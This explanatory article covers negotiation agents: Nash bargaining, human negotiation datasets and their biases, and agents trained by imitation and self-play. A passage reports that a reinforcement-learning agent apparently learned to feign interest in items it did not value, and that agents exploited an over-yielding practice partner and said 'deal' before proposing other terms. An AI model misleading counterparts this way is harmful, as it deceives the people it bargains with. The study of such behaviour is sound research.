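# Negotiation agents: self-interest, cooperation, human bargaining data and unknown counterparts

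## The bargaining problem: scores, walking away and deals that suit both sides

In a negotiation, parties who want different things try to find terms that each prefers to no agreement. A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains for one party. It reads the other side's offers and messages, writes its own, and decides when to sign and when to leave. Businesses already use such programs. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that Walmart used a system from the company Pactum in 2022 to negotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not have handled individually.

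In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out how much the chance to bargain should be worth to each of two people, using the example of two men who barter a book, a ball, a hat and some other small goods. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), a group at Facebook, built a similar game for *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other, and each player sees only their own values for the items. Researchers still train language models on this game, called DealOrNoDeal, including Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) in *Iterative Policy Optimization* and Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *IB-RL*. A single round illustrates most of what makes bargaining hard.

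### What a deal is worth to each side

Utility is the number of points, or the amount of money, that an outcome is worth to one party. A party's fallback value is what it gets if the talks fail. Business schools call this the BATNA, for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Someone selling a bicycle who has a firm offer of $60 from a neighbour has a fallback value of $60. The seller has no reason to take less from anybody else, so $60 is also the seller's reservation price, the least the seller will accept. The buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer will pay, which might be $100.

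Prices from $60 to $100 make up the zone of possible agreement, the terms that leave neither side worse off than no deal. The $40 gap is the surplus. At a price of $90, the seller gets $30 of it, a surplus share of 75%, and the buyer gets the other 25%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for these shares for any buyer's limit *b*, seller's limit *s* and price *p*. The buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, the zone is empty and the right result is no deal.

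In this kind of haggling, every price in the zone yields the same total gain of $40, so a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other. When the parties negotiate several issues, the total can change because they may value those issues differently. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a licensing case in which an inventor expects a regulator to approve an invention and the firm buying the licence doubts it. A bonus payable only on approval therefore looks cheap to the firm and valuable to the inventor, so a contract with a small upfront payment and a large bonus suits both better than the reverse. Negotiators call this log-rolling, which means that each side gives way on what it values less.

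Joint value and Pareto efficiency describe how well a pair has done. Joint value is the sum of both parties' utilities. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Any price in the bicycle's zone is efficient, but when there are several issues to settle, a pair can easily miss an efficient deal. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business-school students bargain over a job offer with several terms at the end of a negotiation course. On average, the pairs reached 87% of the available joint gain.

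### Two books, a hat and three balls

Under the rules of DealOrNoDeal, each player's values for the whole pool add up to 10, every item is worth something to at least one player, and both players score 0 if they fail to agree. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of training gone wrong, a round in which two programs, Alice and Bob, negotiate over two books, one hat and three balls. Alice values each book at 1, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. Bob values each book at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1.

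Alice opened by asking for the balls, the hat and one book. Bob offered her the balls and one book, which would have given each of them 7 points. Alice asked instead for the balls and the hat, and Bob agreed. Alice scored 2 + 6 = 8, while Bob scored 0 because the two books he got were worth nothing to him.

Alice could have scored the same 8 points by taking the books and the balls (2 + 6 = 8) and leaving the hat for Bob, who would then have scored 7. The deal the two programs struck left those 7 points unclaimed.

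There are 24 ways to divide the pool. We can find the efficient ones by starting with Alice holding everything and comparing what she loses with what Bob gains when she gives him each item. If she gives him the hat, she loses 2 points and he gains 7. For each ball, she loses 2 and he gains 1. For each book, she loses 1 and he gains nothing, so she keeps both books in any efficient deal. She gives up the hat first, because Bob gains the most from it for each point she loses, and then the balls one at a time.

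| Alice receives | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Joint value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Books and three balls | 8 | 7 | 15 | 56 |
| Books and two balls | 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| Books and one ball | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| Books only | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

These five are the only efficient deals. In each of the other 19, one side could score more without the other scoring less. The lowest joint value among those 19 is 5, when Alice gets only the hat.

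If Alice cooperates by giving up the hat, she scores 8, the same as in the clumsy deal she struck. But a purely selfish Alice would aim for the 10 points in the top row. Training a program only on its own score will likewise push it towards complete victory as long as its counterparts keep agreeing to it.

### Nash's solution

According to Nash, two sensible players should choose whichever of the five deals has the largest product of gains, where each side's gain is its utility minus its fallback value. The fallbacks in this game are zero, so the gains equal the scores, and the players should choose the deal with scores of 8 and 7, whose product is 56.

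Nash laid down conditions that a reasonable answer ought to meet and proved that only the product meets them all. The players should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If the situation is perfectly symmetric, they should come out equal, which is Nash's way of expressing equal bargaining skill. If they would choose some deal from a long list, they should still choose it after other deals are removed from the list. And because utility has no natural unit, multiplying all of one player's scores by a constant should not change which deal they choose.

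The same example illustrates Nash's proof. Dividing Alice's scores by 8 and Bob's by 7 turns the winning deal into (1, 1). The rescaled scores of the other efficient deals add up to 1.25, 1.89, 1.79 and 1.68, all below 2. No deal can add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would then have a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not be the maximum. All the possibilities therefore fit inside a larger square that is symmetric between the players and has one edge along the line where the scores sum to 2. In that square, the first two conditions pick (1, 1). The real options are a subset of the square that still includes (1, 1), so by the third condition it remains the answer.

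The 8–7 deal also has the highest joint value here, but this result is less robust because joint value adds Alice's points to Bob's as if they were in the same units. If all of Bob's values were tripled, the bottom row, where Bob gets the hat and all the balls, would have the highest total, but 8–7 would still have the highest product.

Nash's third condition has been criticized, and in 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a rule that keeps each side's gain in proportion to the most it could have hoped for. Both players here could hope for 10, so the rule requires equal scores. The pair could reach them only by a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the 8–7 deal and a one-third chance of 6–8, which averages about 7.3 each. The results of the two rules differ by less than a point for each player, and both are far from 8–0.

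When two sides haggle over a price with nothing to fall back on beyond their reservation prices, Nash's solution is the midpoint between those prices. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses this midpoint as a benchmark for language models. For the bicycle, it is $80. The midpoint is a poor forecast because Nash assumed that each player fully knows the other's tastes. Alice did not know Bob's tastes. The only sign of how much Bob valued the hat was Bob's counter-offer, which gave up all three balls and kept the hat.

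### Why the power to walk away matters

Self-interest would lead Alice straight to 10–0 if she didn't need Bob's agreement. Suppose she has one final offer to make, and Bob is certain to accept the 8–7 deal. Demanding everything then gives her an expected score of 10 times the chance that Bob accepts, which beats 8 only if that chance is above 80%. Bob would gain nothing from 10–0. Zhu and colleagues leave such deals out of the zone of possible agreement because a party with nothing to gain may prefer to save the trouble and leave. Real talks run over several rounds, so Alice can open high and come down later, but Bob may quit or run out of time before she does.

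A selfish agent therefore concedes to get a deal, and how much it must concede depends on the other side's alternatives. If Bob has an outside offer worth 5 points, his gain from the 8–7 deal shrinks to 2, and the product of gains is 16. The next row down, 6–8, gives 6 × 3 = 18 and becomes Nash's solution. Bob gets one more ball because his fallback is better, even though he bargains no differently.

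A small experiment with language models shows both the usefulness and the limits of a veto. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. When GPT-4.1 played under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group worse off. Under unanimity, two offers passed, and both benefited every group. In further games with a Qwen model, where one "no" sent every group to its fallback payoff, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. On each of the 83 offers that would have cost a group points, that group's representative voted no.

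So the veto reliably protected the weak party, but it did not ensure deals that suited everybody. An agent can know that its counterpart may refuse and still fail to look for an offer the counterpart would accept. Half the plans in the Qwen games would have benefited everybody, yet the proposer put one forward in only 6 of 60 games, even though it knew that the offer needed three yes votes. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the figure rose to 31.

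### How programs learn to bargain

Alice and Bob were trained in different ways. Bob was trained by imitation learning, which teaches a model to reproduce recorded behaviour. Chawla and colleagues followed the method of Lewis and colleagues, who collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to predict each next word and the final division of the items. For language models, this step is usually called supervised fine-tuning. The trained model writes fluent messages, but the training doesn't reward it for getting a good deal.

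Reinforcement learning supplies that reward. The model completes a negotiation, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat its choices if the score was above average. Alice began as a copy of the imitation model and was then trained this way, with its own points as the score.

Such training takes thousands of negotiations, far more than human volunteers can conveniently provide, so the agent needs a simulated partner. In self-play, that partner is a copy of the agent or a related model. Lewis and colleagues used a frozen copy of the imitation model, because when both sides kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. Alice therefore trained against Bob, the frozen copy, and what Alice learned depended partly on how readily Bob accepted a deal.

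### Two ways to average a score

To say which agent bargains best, a researcher has to decide what to do with the talks that failed. One choice is to average over agreements only. The other counts every negotiation and scores a failure at the fallback value:

average over all talks = agreement rate × average over deals + (1 − agreement rate) × fallback value

The choice can reverse a ranking. Lewis and colleagues tested four agents against people. Two of them planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message.

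| Agent | Average over deals | Agreement rate | Average over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 6.2 | 76.5% | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4 | 67.3% | 4.3 |
| Imitation with planning | 7.1 | 72.1% | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.0 | 57.2% | 4.6 |

Among talks that end in a deal, the last agent scores highest by a clear margin and plain imitation scores lowest. Across all talks, including those that end without one, the last agent comes third, just behind plain imitation.

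In several studies, agents that scored higher on the deals they closed scored lower once failed talks were counted. With human partners in Chawla and colleagues' study, an agent trained only on its own points scored 6.96 on deals, compared with 6.32 for one with a fairness term in its reward. Over all talks it scored 5.58 to the other's 5.99, though the agents' scores over all talks did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues report utility on agreed deals only. Against the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agent that had trained with that model as its practice partner averaged 0.612 and closed 86.4% of its talks, while one whose practice partner had been learning alongside it averaged 0.575 and closed 98.4%. Counting failed talks as zero reverses the order, with averages of 0.529 and 0.566 respectively. In about 120,000 negotiations between agents, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents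 earned more points overall but fewer per deal in talks with several issues.

The average score over completed deals measures how good the terms were when an agent reached a deal. It is a seriously flawed measure of skill because it leaves out talks that the agent may have ruined by demanding too much. An agent could raise this average by refusing all but very favorable deals. When an agent bears the consequences of failed talks, the average over all talks is the better measure.

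Some zeros in DealOrNoDeal come from misunderstandings, because two players also score nothing if they record different divisions at the end. The comparison between agents also depends heavily on the fallback being zero. By the formula above, a fallback of one point would bring Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent level with the agent that only imitates people, even if nobody behaved differently. A high agreement rate isn't always a good sign either. In roughly 35% of the price negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues generated, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than walking away.

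## What human negotiation data record, and the biases in them

Bob, the program that agreed to take two worthless books, had learned to bargain by copying people. Developers use records of human negotiations to train agents to do what the people did and to forecast how a person will respond to an offer. Common human mistakes in the records make a copying agent worse at bargaining, but forecasts must account for those mistakes to be accurate.

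### The main collections

Most of the recorded conversations come from paid workers playing a role. For DealOrNoDeal, Lewis and colleagues recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for the maximum score.

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) built the CraigslistBargain dataset from 1,402 real postings on the classified-ads site Craigslist. One worker played the seller and another the buyer. Both saw the asking price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The players could offer extras such as free delivery, which makes the conversations more natural but the results harder to score.

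*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) had pairs of workers play campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player valued one kind of package at 5 points, another at 4 and the last at 3, in a random order. Players received $2 plus 8.33 cents a point. If either walked away, both got the equivalent of 5 points.

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) contains disputes rather than new deals. In the scenario, a buyer who wanted a basketball jersey for a sick nephew claims that the seller sent the wrong one, and each has posted bad reviews of the other. Before the talks, participants divided 100 points among four goals, such as a refund or an apology, and their bonus of up to $3 depended on those points. GPT-4 played the other side when no human partner turned up within seven minutes, so anyone who wants purely human data has to filter out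 those dialogues.

The largest collection comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, where people spend their own money. A buyer can answer a seller's list price with a lower offer. Each side could then make up to three offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed a year of these exchanges on the American site, for items listed at up to $1,000.

| Collection | Size | Subject | Ended in a deal |
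|---|---|---|---|
| DealOrNoDeal | 5,808 dialogues | Books, hats and balls | 80.1% |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 dialogues | Price of an advertised item | 91% in a separate sample |
| CaSiNo | 1,030 dialogues | Camping supplies | 96.5% |
| KODIS | 4,061 participants | A disputed purchase | About 82% |
| eBay Best Offer | 25.4 million exchanges | Price of a listed item | 45.4% |

Newer collections of human negotiations are often small. *ACE* (2024), for example, uses 40 transcribed conversations in which business students haggled over cars. Other new collections are synthetic. ChatGPT wrote the 840 job negotiations and 1,648 resource negotiations in *PRISMA* (2026). Such dialogues may be useful for training, but they are poor evidence of how people bargain. Researchers therefore keep using older datasets. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), for instance, tests its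 method on CaSiNo and DealOrNoDeal.

### What the method of collection adds

The high agreement rates partly reflect the design of the games. In DealOrNoDeal and CaSiNo, there is always a deal that leaves both players better off than walking away. On eBay, there may be no price that both buyer and seller would accept, so ending without a deal may have been the right outcome in many of the failed exchanges. A model trained only on the games gets few examples of people walking away from a bad deal. Chawla and colleagues, who trained Alice and Bob, say this shortage is why Bob will agree to almost anything.

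Low pay is another problem. A DealOrNoDeal worker who pushed a deal from 5 points to 7 earned nothing extra, because the bonus required a maximal score. In CaSiNo, two more points earned 17 cents. Backus and Tadelis (2020) report in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* that people on eBay also haggle less over cheap items. Below about $50, buyers were more likely to pay the asking price, and sellers who got an offer were more likely to accept it than to counter. This suggests that haggling takes about the same time and effort whatever the price, in which case experiments with small stakes may be a poor guide to how people bargain over large ones.

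CaSiNo's designers worried that the average person negotiates badly, so they first showed every player a video that advised opening high, discussing preferences, expressing emotion and giving reasons. They later removed dialogues that showed little effort or contained swearing. A model trained on CaSiNo therefore learns partly what the video taught, and its training data include few lazy or abusive counterparts.

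In KODIS, about 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking out, compared with 3.5% of the CaSiNo talks. Hale and colleagues attribute the difference to anger and entrenched positions. In the disputes that failed, sellers responded angrily to the buyers' anger, which made the buyers angrier. The comparison is loose because of CaSiNo's coaching and filtering, and because the payoffs differed. Walking out of a KODIS dispute paid 70 cents, more than a deal that secured less than about 23% of a person's points, so some of those who left may have earned more by leaving.

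### Anchors, fixed pies and rival proposals

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the information, time and mental capacity to find the best choice, so they search until they find one that is good enough. This idea is called bounded rationality. A person in Alice's position faces 24 possible divisions and doesn't know what the other player wants. Taking the first offer worth 6 points may be a sensible use of effort, especially for 15 cents, but it leaves value unclaimed. About 23% of the deals people made in DealOrNoDeal were not Pareto-efficient.

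Some errors push most people in the same direction, so collecting more data doesn't average them out. One is anchoring, in which an opening number pulls later judgements towards it. In three experiments by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler (2001), whichever party made the first offer got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other party focused on the opener's alternatives or reservation price, or on its own target. In 2006 Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie pooled studies of this kind and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the outcome. Following an anchor isn't always a mistake, because a first offer from someone who knows the goods can carry information about their value.

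Negotiators also commonly assume a fixed pie, meaning that the other side wants the same things in the same order, so every gain must come at its expense. Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec (1996) pooled 32 experiments in which both parties wanted the same outcome on some issues. Negotiators failed to notice this about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases they settled on terms that both liked less.

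CaSiNo shows how many points players can lose by making this assumption. Suppose one camper ranks the goods food, water, firewood and the other ranks them in reverse. If each takes all three packages of their favourite and they share the water, they score 42 points between them. A division that ignores their priorities yields 36 on average. The players did find some of this extra value, since joint scores rose with the amount available (a correlation of 0.425). But the video had told them to discuss their preferences, and people without that advice may do worse.

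People also think less of a proposal when a rival makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for nuclear disarmament. When told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44% when told that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had. Again, some suspicion is reasonable, because a rival's offer is evidence that the rival benefits from it. Listeners can safely ignore who proposed the terms only if they already know what the terms are worth.

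Behavior that looks like a bias in negotiation data can be a reasonable strategy. On eBay, sellers who ask for a multiple of $100 receive first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who ask for similar amounts, but they are also 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis argue that a round price is a sensible way to tell buyers that the seller will take less. An agent trained to avoid round prices would get higher offers but fewer sales.

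### Mistakes, preferences and the logit rule

The ultimatum game makes it especially hard to tell a mistake from a preference. One player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first experiment in 1982, and hundreds have followed. Proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time.

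These refusals could be mistakes. In daily life, turning down a poor offer teaches others to make better ones, and people may carry the habit into a single game with a stranger, where it earns nothing. Or people may know exactly what they are giving up and prefer losing $2 to accepting unfair treatment. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt later expressed this kind of concern for fairness as a formula.

To compare these readings, we need a model of imperfect choice. In the logit rule, also called quantal response, the chance that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). If accepting is worth *u* and refusing is worth 0, then

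chance of refusing = 1 / (1 + exp(β × *u*))

The number β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the better option. In between, people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. For a responder who cares only about money, measured in dollars, the rule gives these results:

| β | Refuses $2 | Refuses $5 |
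|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 27% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |

None of these rows fits human behavior, because people refuse $2 or less about half the time and almost never refuse an even split. Under the rule, a responder who cares only about money refuses a positive offer at most half the time, and a β low enough to bring refusals of $2 close to half also predicts many refusals of $5. Suppose instead that the unfairness of a $2 offer bothers the responder as much as losing $2 would. Accepting it is then worth 0, so the responder refuses it half the time at any β. At β = 1, the same responder still accepts $5 more than 99% of the time.

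Random error alone can't explain the refusals. A concern for fairness can, but so could a mistaken habit, which would also be systematic. In a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount, people accepted lower offers from a chance device than from a person who stood to gain, which supports the fairness reading. Steffen Andersen and colleagues found in 2011 that people refuse offers of a given percentage less often when the sums are very large. This could be because people drop a habit when it would lose them a lot of money, or because they do care about fairness but not enough to give up that much for it.

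The logit rule can't settle the matter either, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all its predictions unchanged. Choices alone therefore don't show whether someone cares little about the outcome or chooses carelessly.

Whether an agent should accept an offer of $2 depends on what its client wants. If the client wants only money and will never meet the other party again, an agent that copies human refusals loses $2 each time. If the client would have refused on principle, an agent that accepts misrepresents the client. Developers can't infer a client's wishes from how strangers behaved, so they have to ask.

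On both readings, a selfish agent making the offer does better by being fair. Offering $2 of the $10 earns $8 about half the time, or $4 on average, while offering $5 earns close to $5. An agent that assumed responders cared only about money would offer too little.

Many people who bargained with Lewis and colleagues' toughest programs also took 0 points rather than give in to an opponent that wouldn't compromise. This is weaker evidence than an ultimatum experiment because, at the pay rates used to collect DealOrNoDeal, most of the points they gave up were worth no money. We therefore can't infer from these refusals how much people would sacrifice.

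### Splitting the difference

The eBay records allow a much larger test of these ideas, and much of the behaviour in them fits standard theory. The 2020 journal version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that a third of the exchanges end in immediate agreement and that better outside options improve a bargainer's results. Patient buyers also seem to get lower prices. For used goods, Backus and colleagues found that buyers who chose the slowest shipping, a sign that they could wait, paid about 7 percentage points less, measured as a share of the item's usual price.

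Standard theory doesn't explain how often people split the difference. The most common first offer is half the list price, and the most common first counter-offer is midway between that offer and the list price. An offer exactly halfway between the previous two offers was also 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than expected from its generosity alone. For an item listed at $100, the estimates imply that a first offer of $50 did about as well as one of $56, and better than one of $55.

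A logit rule based on money can't produce this pattern, because it always makes a better offer more likely to succeed. The sellers seem to be following a norm. Economists have since found the same pattern in settings ranging from rickshaw fares to trade tariffs.

Backus and Tadelis point out that bargainers can abuse the norm, because they themselves set the two numbers whose midpoint seems fair. If a buyer offers $60 for the bicycle and the seller asks $100, the midpoint is $80. If the seller asks $140, the midpoint is $100, the most the buyer will pay. But a seller who asks for a lot and refuses to move risks losing the sale. Among exchanges that ended when the seller responded to the buyer's second offer, sellers who accepted had come down by $13.37 on average, while those who declined had come down by only $5.64, although they had started from higher prices.

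The eBay records don't contain reservation prices, so when a seller declines $60, nobody can tell whether the seller was stubborn or valued the item at more than that. *Two new large datasets on real-world negotiations, freely available for research*, a notice from the International Association for Conflict Management, describes a set of wholesale used-car sales that helps with this problem. It covers more than 250,000 auctions followed by bargaining and includes the sellers' secret reserve prices.

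### Copying people or predicting them

A model trained to imitate these records reproduces whatever is common in them, including the errors. It would learn to open at half price, counter at the midpoint and accept offers to save effort. Accepting to save effort is often reasonable for a worker paid 15 cents a dialogue, but rarely for an agent negotiating with a client's money. The model also blends the behavior of experts and beginners, although experienced eBay buyers and sellers tend to get better prices.

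A model trained to imitate people can negotiate worse than they do. He et al. trained a model on the words of the CraigslistBargain dialogues and had it haggle with people. They scored each deal so that an agent got 1 for reaching its own target price and 0 for the midpoint between the two sides' targets. People averaged −0.07 and the model −0.32. Phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" are frequent in the data, so the model produced them often and agreed too soon.

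Relying on game theory instead of human data has also failed. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews agents built to bargain with people. One negotiated a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain by following an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The agent never softened its terms, because under the theory it had no reason to. People found this frustrating, and the talks often collapsed.

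In a later game, equilibrium agents scored lower than human players because people rejected most of their selfish final offers. An agent called SIGAL, which had learned from human games how people make and answer offers, beat both without having to bargain like a person. It used the data to predict which offers would succeed, then chose among them for its own benefit. But the predictions apply to only one kind of game, and Kraus reports that a completely new setting required a lot of fresh data.

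Human records also contain knowledge about wording that theory doesn't supply. In 2016 eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach messages to their offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) estimate that the option cut the rate of failed talks by 14% among those who used it. The benefit grew as regular users learned what to write, and messages resembling those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed.

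Bergemann and colleagues describe a system by Green and Plunkett (2022) that used eBay's past transactions in much the same way as SIGAL used its games. The trained buyers did better than human ones by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. Their success depends on sellers continuing to respond as they did in the records. If many buyers adopted such agents, sellers could raise list prices or refuse low offers, and the old data would no longer predict what they accept.

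## Imitating people, then practising against a copy

Lewis and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate people and then had it practise against a frozen copy of itself. Many later researchers adopted this procedure. It has a serious fault, which is that the copy, which stands in for a person, gives in too easily. The same problem can affect any agent that trains against a simulated person.

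The results below are outdated as evidence of what AI can do. They come from small, specialised networks built between 2017 and 2023, and today's language models write and plan far better.

### Imitate, practise, plan

The network first reads six numbers, which give the quantity of each of the three kinds of item and its value to one player, and then reads the conversation word by word. Each recorded conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. The network learned to predict both players' words, so it could later simulate a counterpart as well as write its own messages.

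For practice against the frozen copy, Lewis and colleagues used a method called REINFORCE, in which the learner's final score determines the reward for every word it wrote. For the word at position *t* in a dialogue of *T* words, the reward is

*R* = γ^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − μ)

Here *r* is the learner's score, μ is its running average over earlier dialogues, and γ is 0.95. If the learner usually scores 6 and this time scores 8, its last word gets a reward of 2 and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.2. Every word gets some credit, including any that hurt the learner's chances, so the method needs many dialogues to tell good messages from bad, and Lewis and colleagues used 4,086.

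Nothing in this reward requires normal English, so the learner's language can drift. Besides freezing the partner, the researchers limited this drift by following every four reinforcement updates with an imitation update on human dialogues. Some drift remained, as the learner's perplexity on human messages (roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among at each step) rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

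During the negotiation, the network plans each message by drafting ten candidates and simulating five continuations of the conversation after each, writing both sides' words. It sends the candidate with the highest average score. This counteracts the imitator's tendency to agree too soon, which occurs partly because people accept offers in a few standard phrases but word their counter-offers in many ways.

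### Strong against the copy, weaker against people

In the table below, a failed negotiation counts as zero points.

| Agent | Agent's score against the copy | Copy's score | Deals with the copy | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.1 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

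The agent that scored highest against the copy also closed the most deals with it, so tough bargaining seemed to have no downside. With people, the same agent closed the fewest deals, and its average score fell from 8.3 to 4.6. It still beat its human counterparts, who averaged 4.2, but the two sides together averaged only 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people bargained with the plain imitator.

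The agents that pursued points often repeated a demand in slightly different words, which worked better on the copy than on people. The toughest one also annoyed people by opening a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then proposing something else. Lewis and colleagues suggest it learned this from the human dialogues, where such words usually come near the end and the other player rarely objects to what follows.

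Some agents also pretended to want items they didn't need. In one negotiation, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and four books and a ball at nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books as well, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

Lewis and colleagues describe this as learned deception, since nobody programmed it and the people in the data were generally honest. The transcript alone isn't enough to establish deception, because an agent that opens by demanding nearly everything will sometimes ask for items it doesn't value and drop them later, without estimating what the other side believes. In both cases, the person sees a compromise even though the agent gave up nothing it valued.

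### A partner that gives in

Chawla and colleagues attribute the poor results with people to the practice partner, which accepts bad terms because it was trained on dialogues that mostly end in a deal. A learner that holds out against this partner gets better terms and is rewarded, so it learns to hold out more. It rarely faces the main risk of refusing to concede, which is that the other side may leave. Planning has the same weakness because its simulated continuations also come from a network trained on those dialogues.

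Two agents trained this way can deadlock. Chawla and colleagues had one negotiate with a copy of itself over a book, two hats and two balls. The first agent valued each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, and the second had the reverse values. Both valued the book at 2. Giving the hats to the first agent and the balls to the second would have earned each 6 points, with only the book left to negotiate. Both kept asking for the book until the conversation reached its length limit, and both scored 0.

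With people, 19.8% of this agent's negotiations ended without a deal, and stubbornness was only part of the reason. In one published transcript, the agent first asked for the books and hats, which would have given it all 10 of its points and left the person with 6. The person asked for the books instead. The agent then demanded the books and balls, which would have given it 6 points and the person none, and the person left. The second demand was worse for both sides than the first, so the agent was incompetent as well as selfish.

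Clerical errors also inflate some of the failure rates. In nearly 30% of Chawla and colleagues' negotiations, the person and the agent entered different final divisions, mostly because one of them made a mistake. The researchers corrected these by hand where they could. Lewis and colleagues counted such mismatches as failures, which may partly explain why their reinforcement-learning agent failed in 32.7% of its talks with people.

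### Separating the move from its wording

He and colleagues tackled the drift in language by dividing the agent into three parts. A parser uses simple rules to turn each incoming message into a short code, called a coarse dialogue act. For example, "I am willing to pay $15" becomes *propose(price=15)*. A manager, a neural network that receives only the item's details and these codes, chooses the next act. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and inserts the new price.

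Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so the agent's sentences still come from people no matter how long it trains. The manager also has far less to learn, because there are fewer than ten kinds of act. But the codes leave out a lot. For instance, a seller's offer of free delivery reaches the manager only as a price.

For comparison, the researchers also trained agents that chose every word themselves. Without the imitation updates that had kept Lewis and colleagues' agent close to normal English, these agents ended up repeating a few sentences. In bargaining over Craigslist items, three sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the agent rewarded for its own score. Agents rewarded for fairness or for long conversations each used only three sentences.

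The next table shows how people and several of the agents did when haggling with people. As before, a score of 1 means a deal at the agent's target price, and 0 means a deal at the midpoint between the two sides' targets. The last column counts each failure as −1, the penalty used in training.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Score on deals | Agreement rate | Average over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
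| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |
| Imitation of acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
| Imitation of acts, with pricing rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning on acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |

Separating moves from wording made the trained agent sound more human but did not make it bargain more sensibly. It insisted on its price and reached a deal in only 22% of its talks. According to He and colleagues, this was because its practice partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed. The agent scored worst of all on the reward it had trained on. Counting failed talks as 0 would put both reinforcement-learning agents on top, but that treats a lost sale as equal to a deal at the midpoint, which is usually too generous.

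The agent with pricing rules did best. It learned from people which kind of move to make, but a hand-written rule set the price of each counter-offer halfway between the two sides' current offers. The agent also rejected any offer below its minimum. A basic rule for conceding was more useful than thousands of practice dialogues with a partner that rarely made it concede.

### Practising against eBay's records

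An agent can learn to play chess very well by practising against a copy of itself. Green and Plunkett (2023) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that chess has two players and one's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent also holds up against a weaker one. Bargaining lacks this guarantee because refusing a deal can hurt both sides, so the best offer depends on how the particular counterpart will respond. Green and Plunkett therefore trained their eBay agents to exploit human habits.

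Their agents couldn't learn on eBay itself because that would have taken millions of offers. Instead, the researchers trained a neural network on the site's bargaining records to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers reply. The records cover 98 million listings from May 2012 to June 2013, according to *best offer sequential bargaining*, a data page from NBER, an American economics research organisation. The agents then bargained with millions of simulated people in a couple of days.

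*The Science of the Deal* (2022), Green and Plunkett's original paper on these agents, reports that simple strategies based on the agents' behaviour bought more items at lower prices than human buyers did, and sold more items at higher prices than human sellers did.

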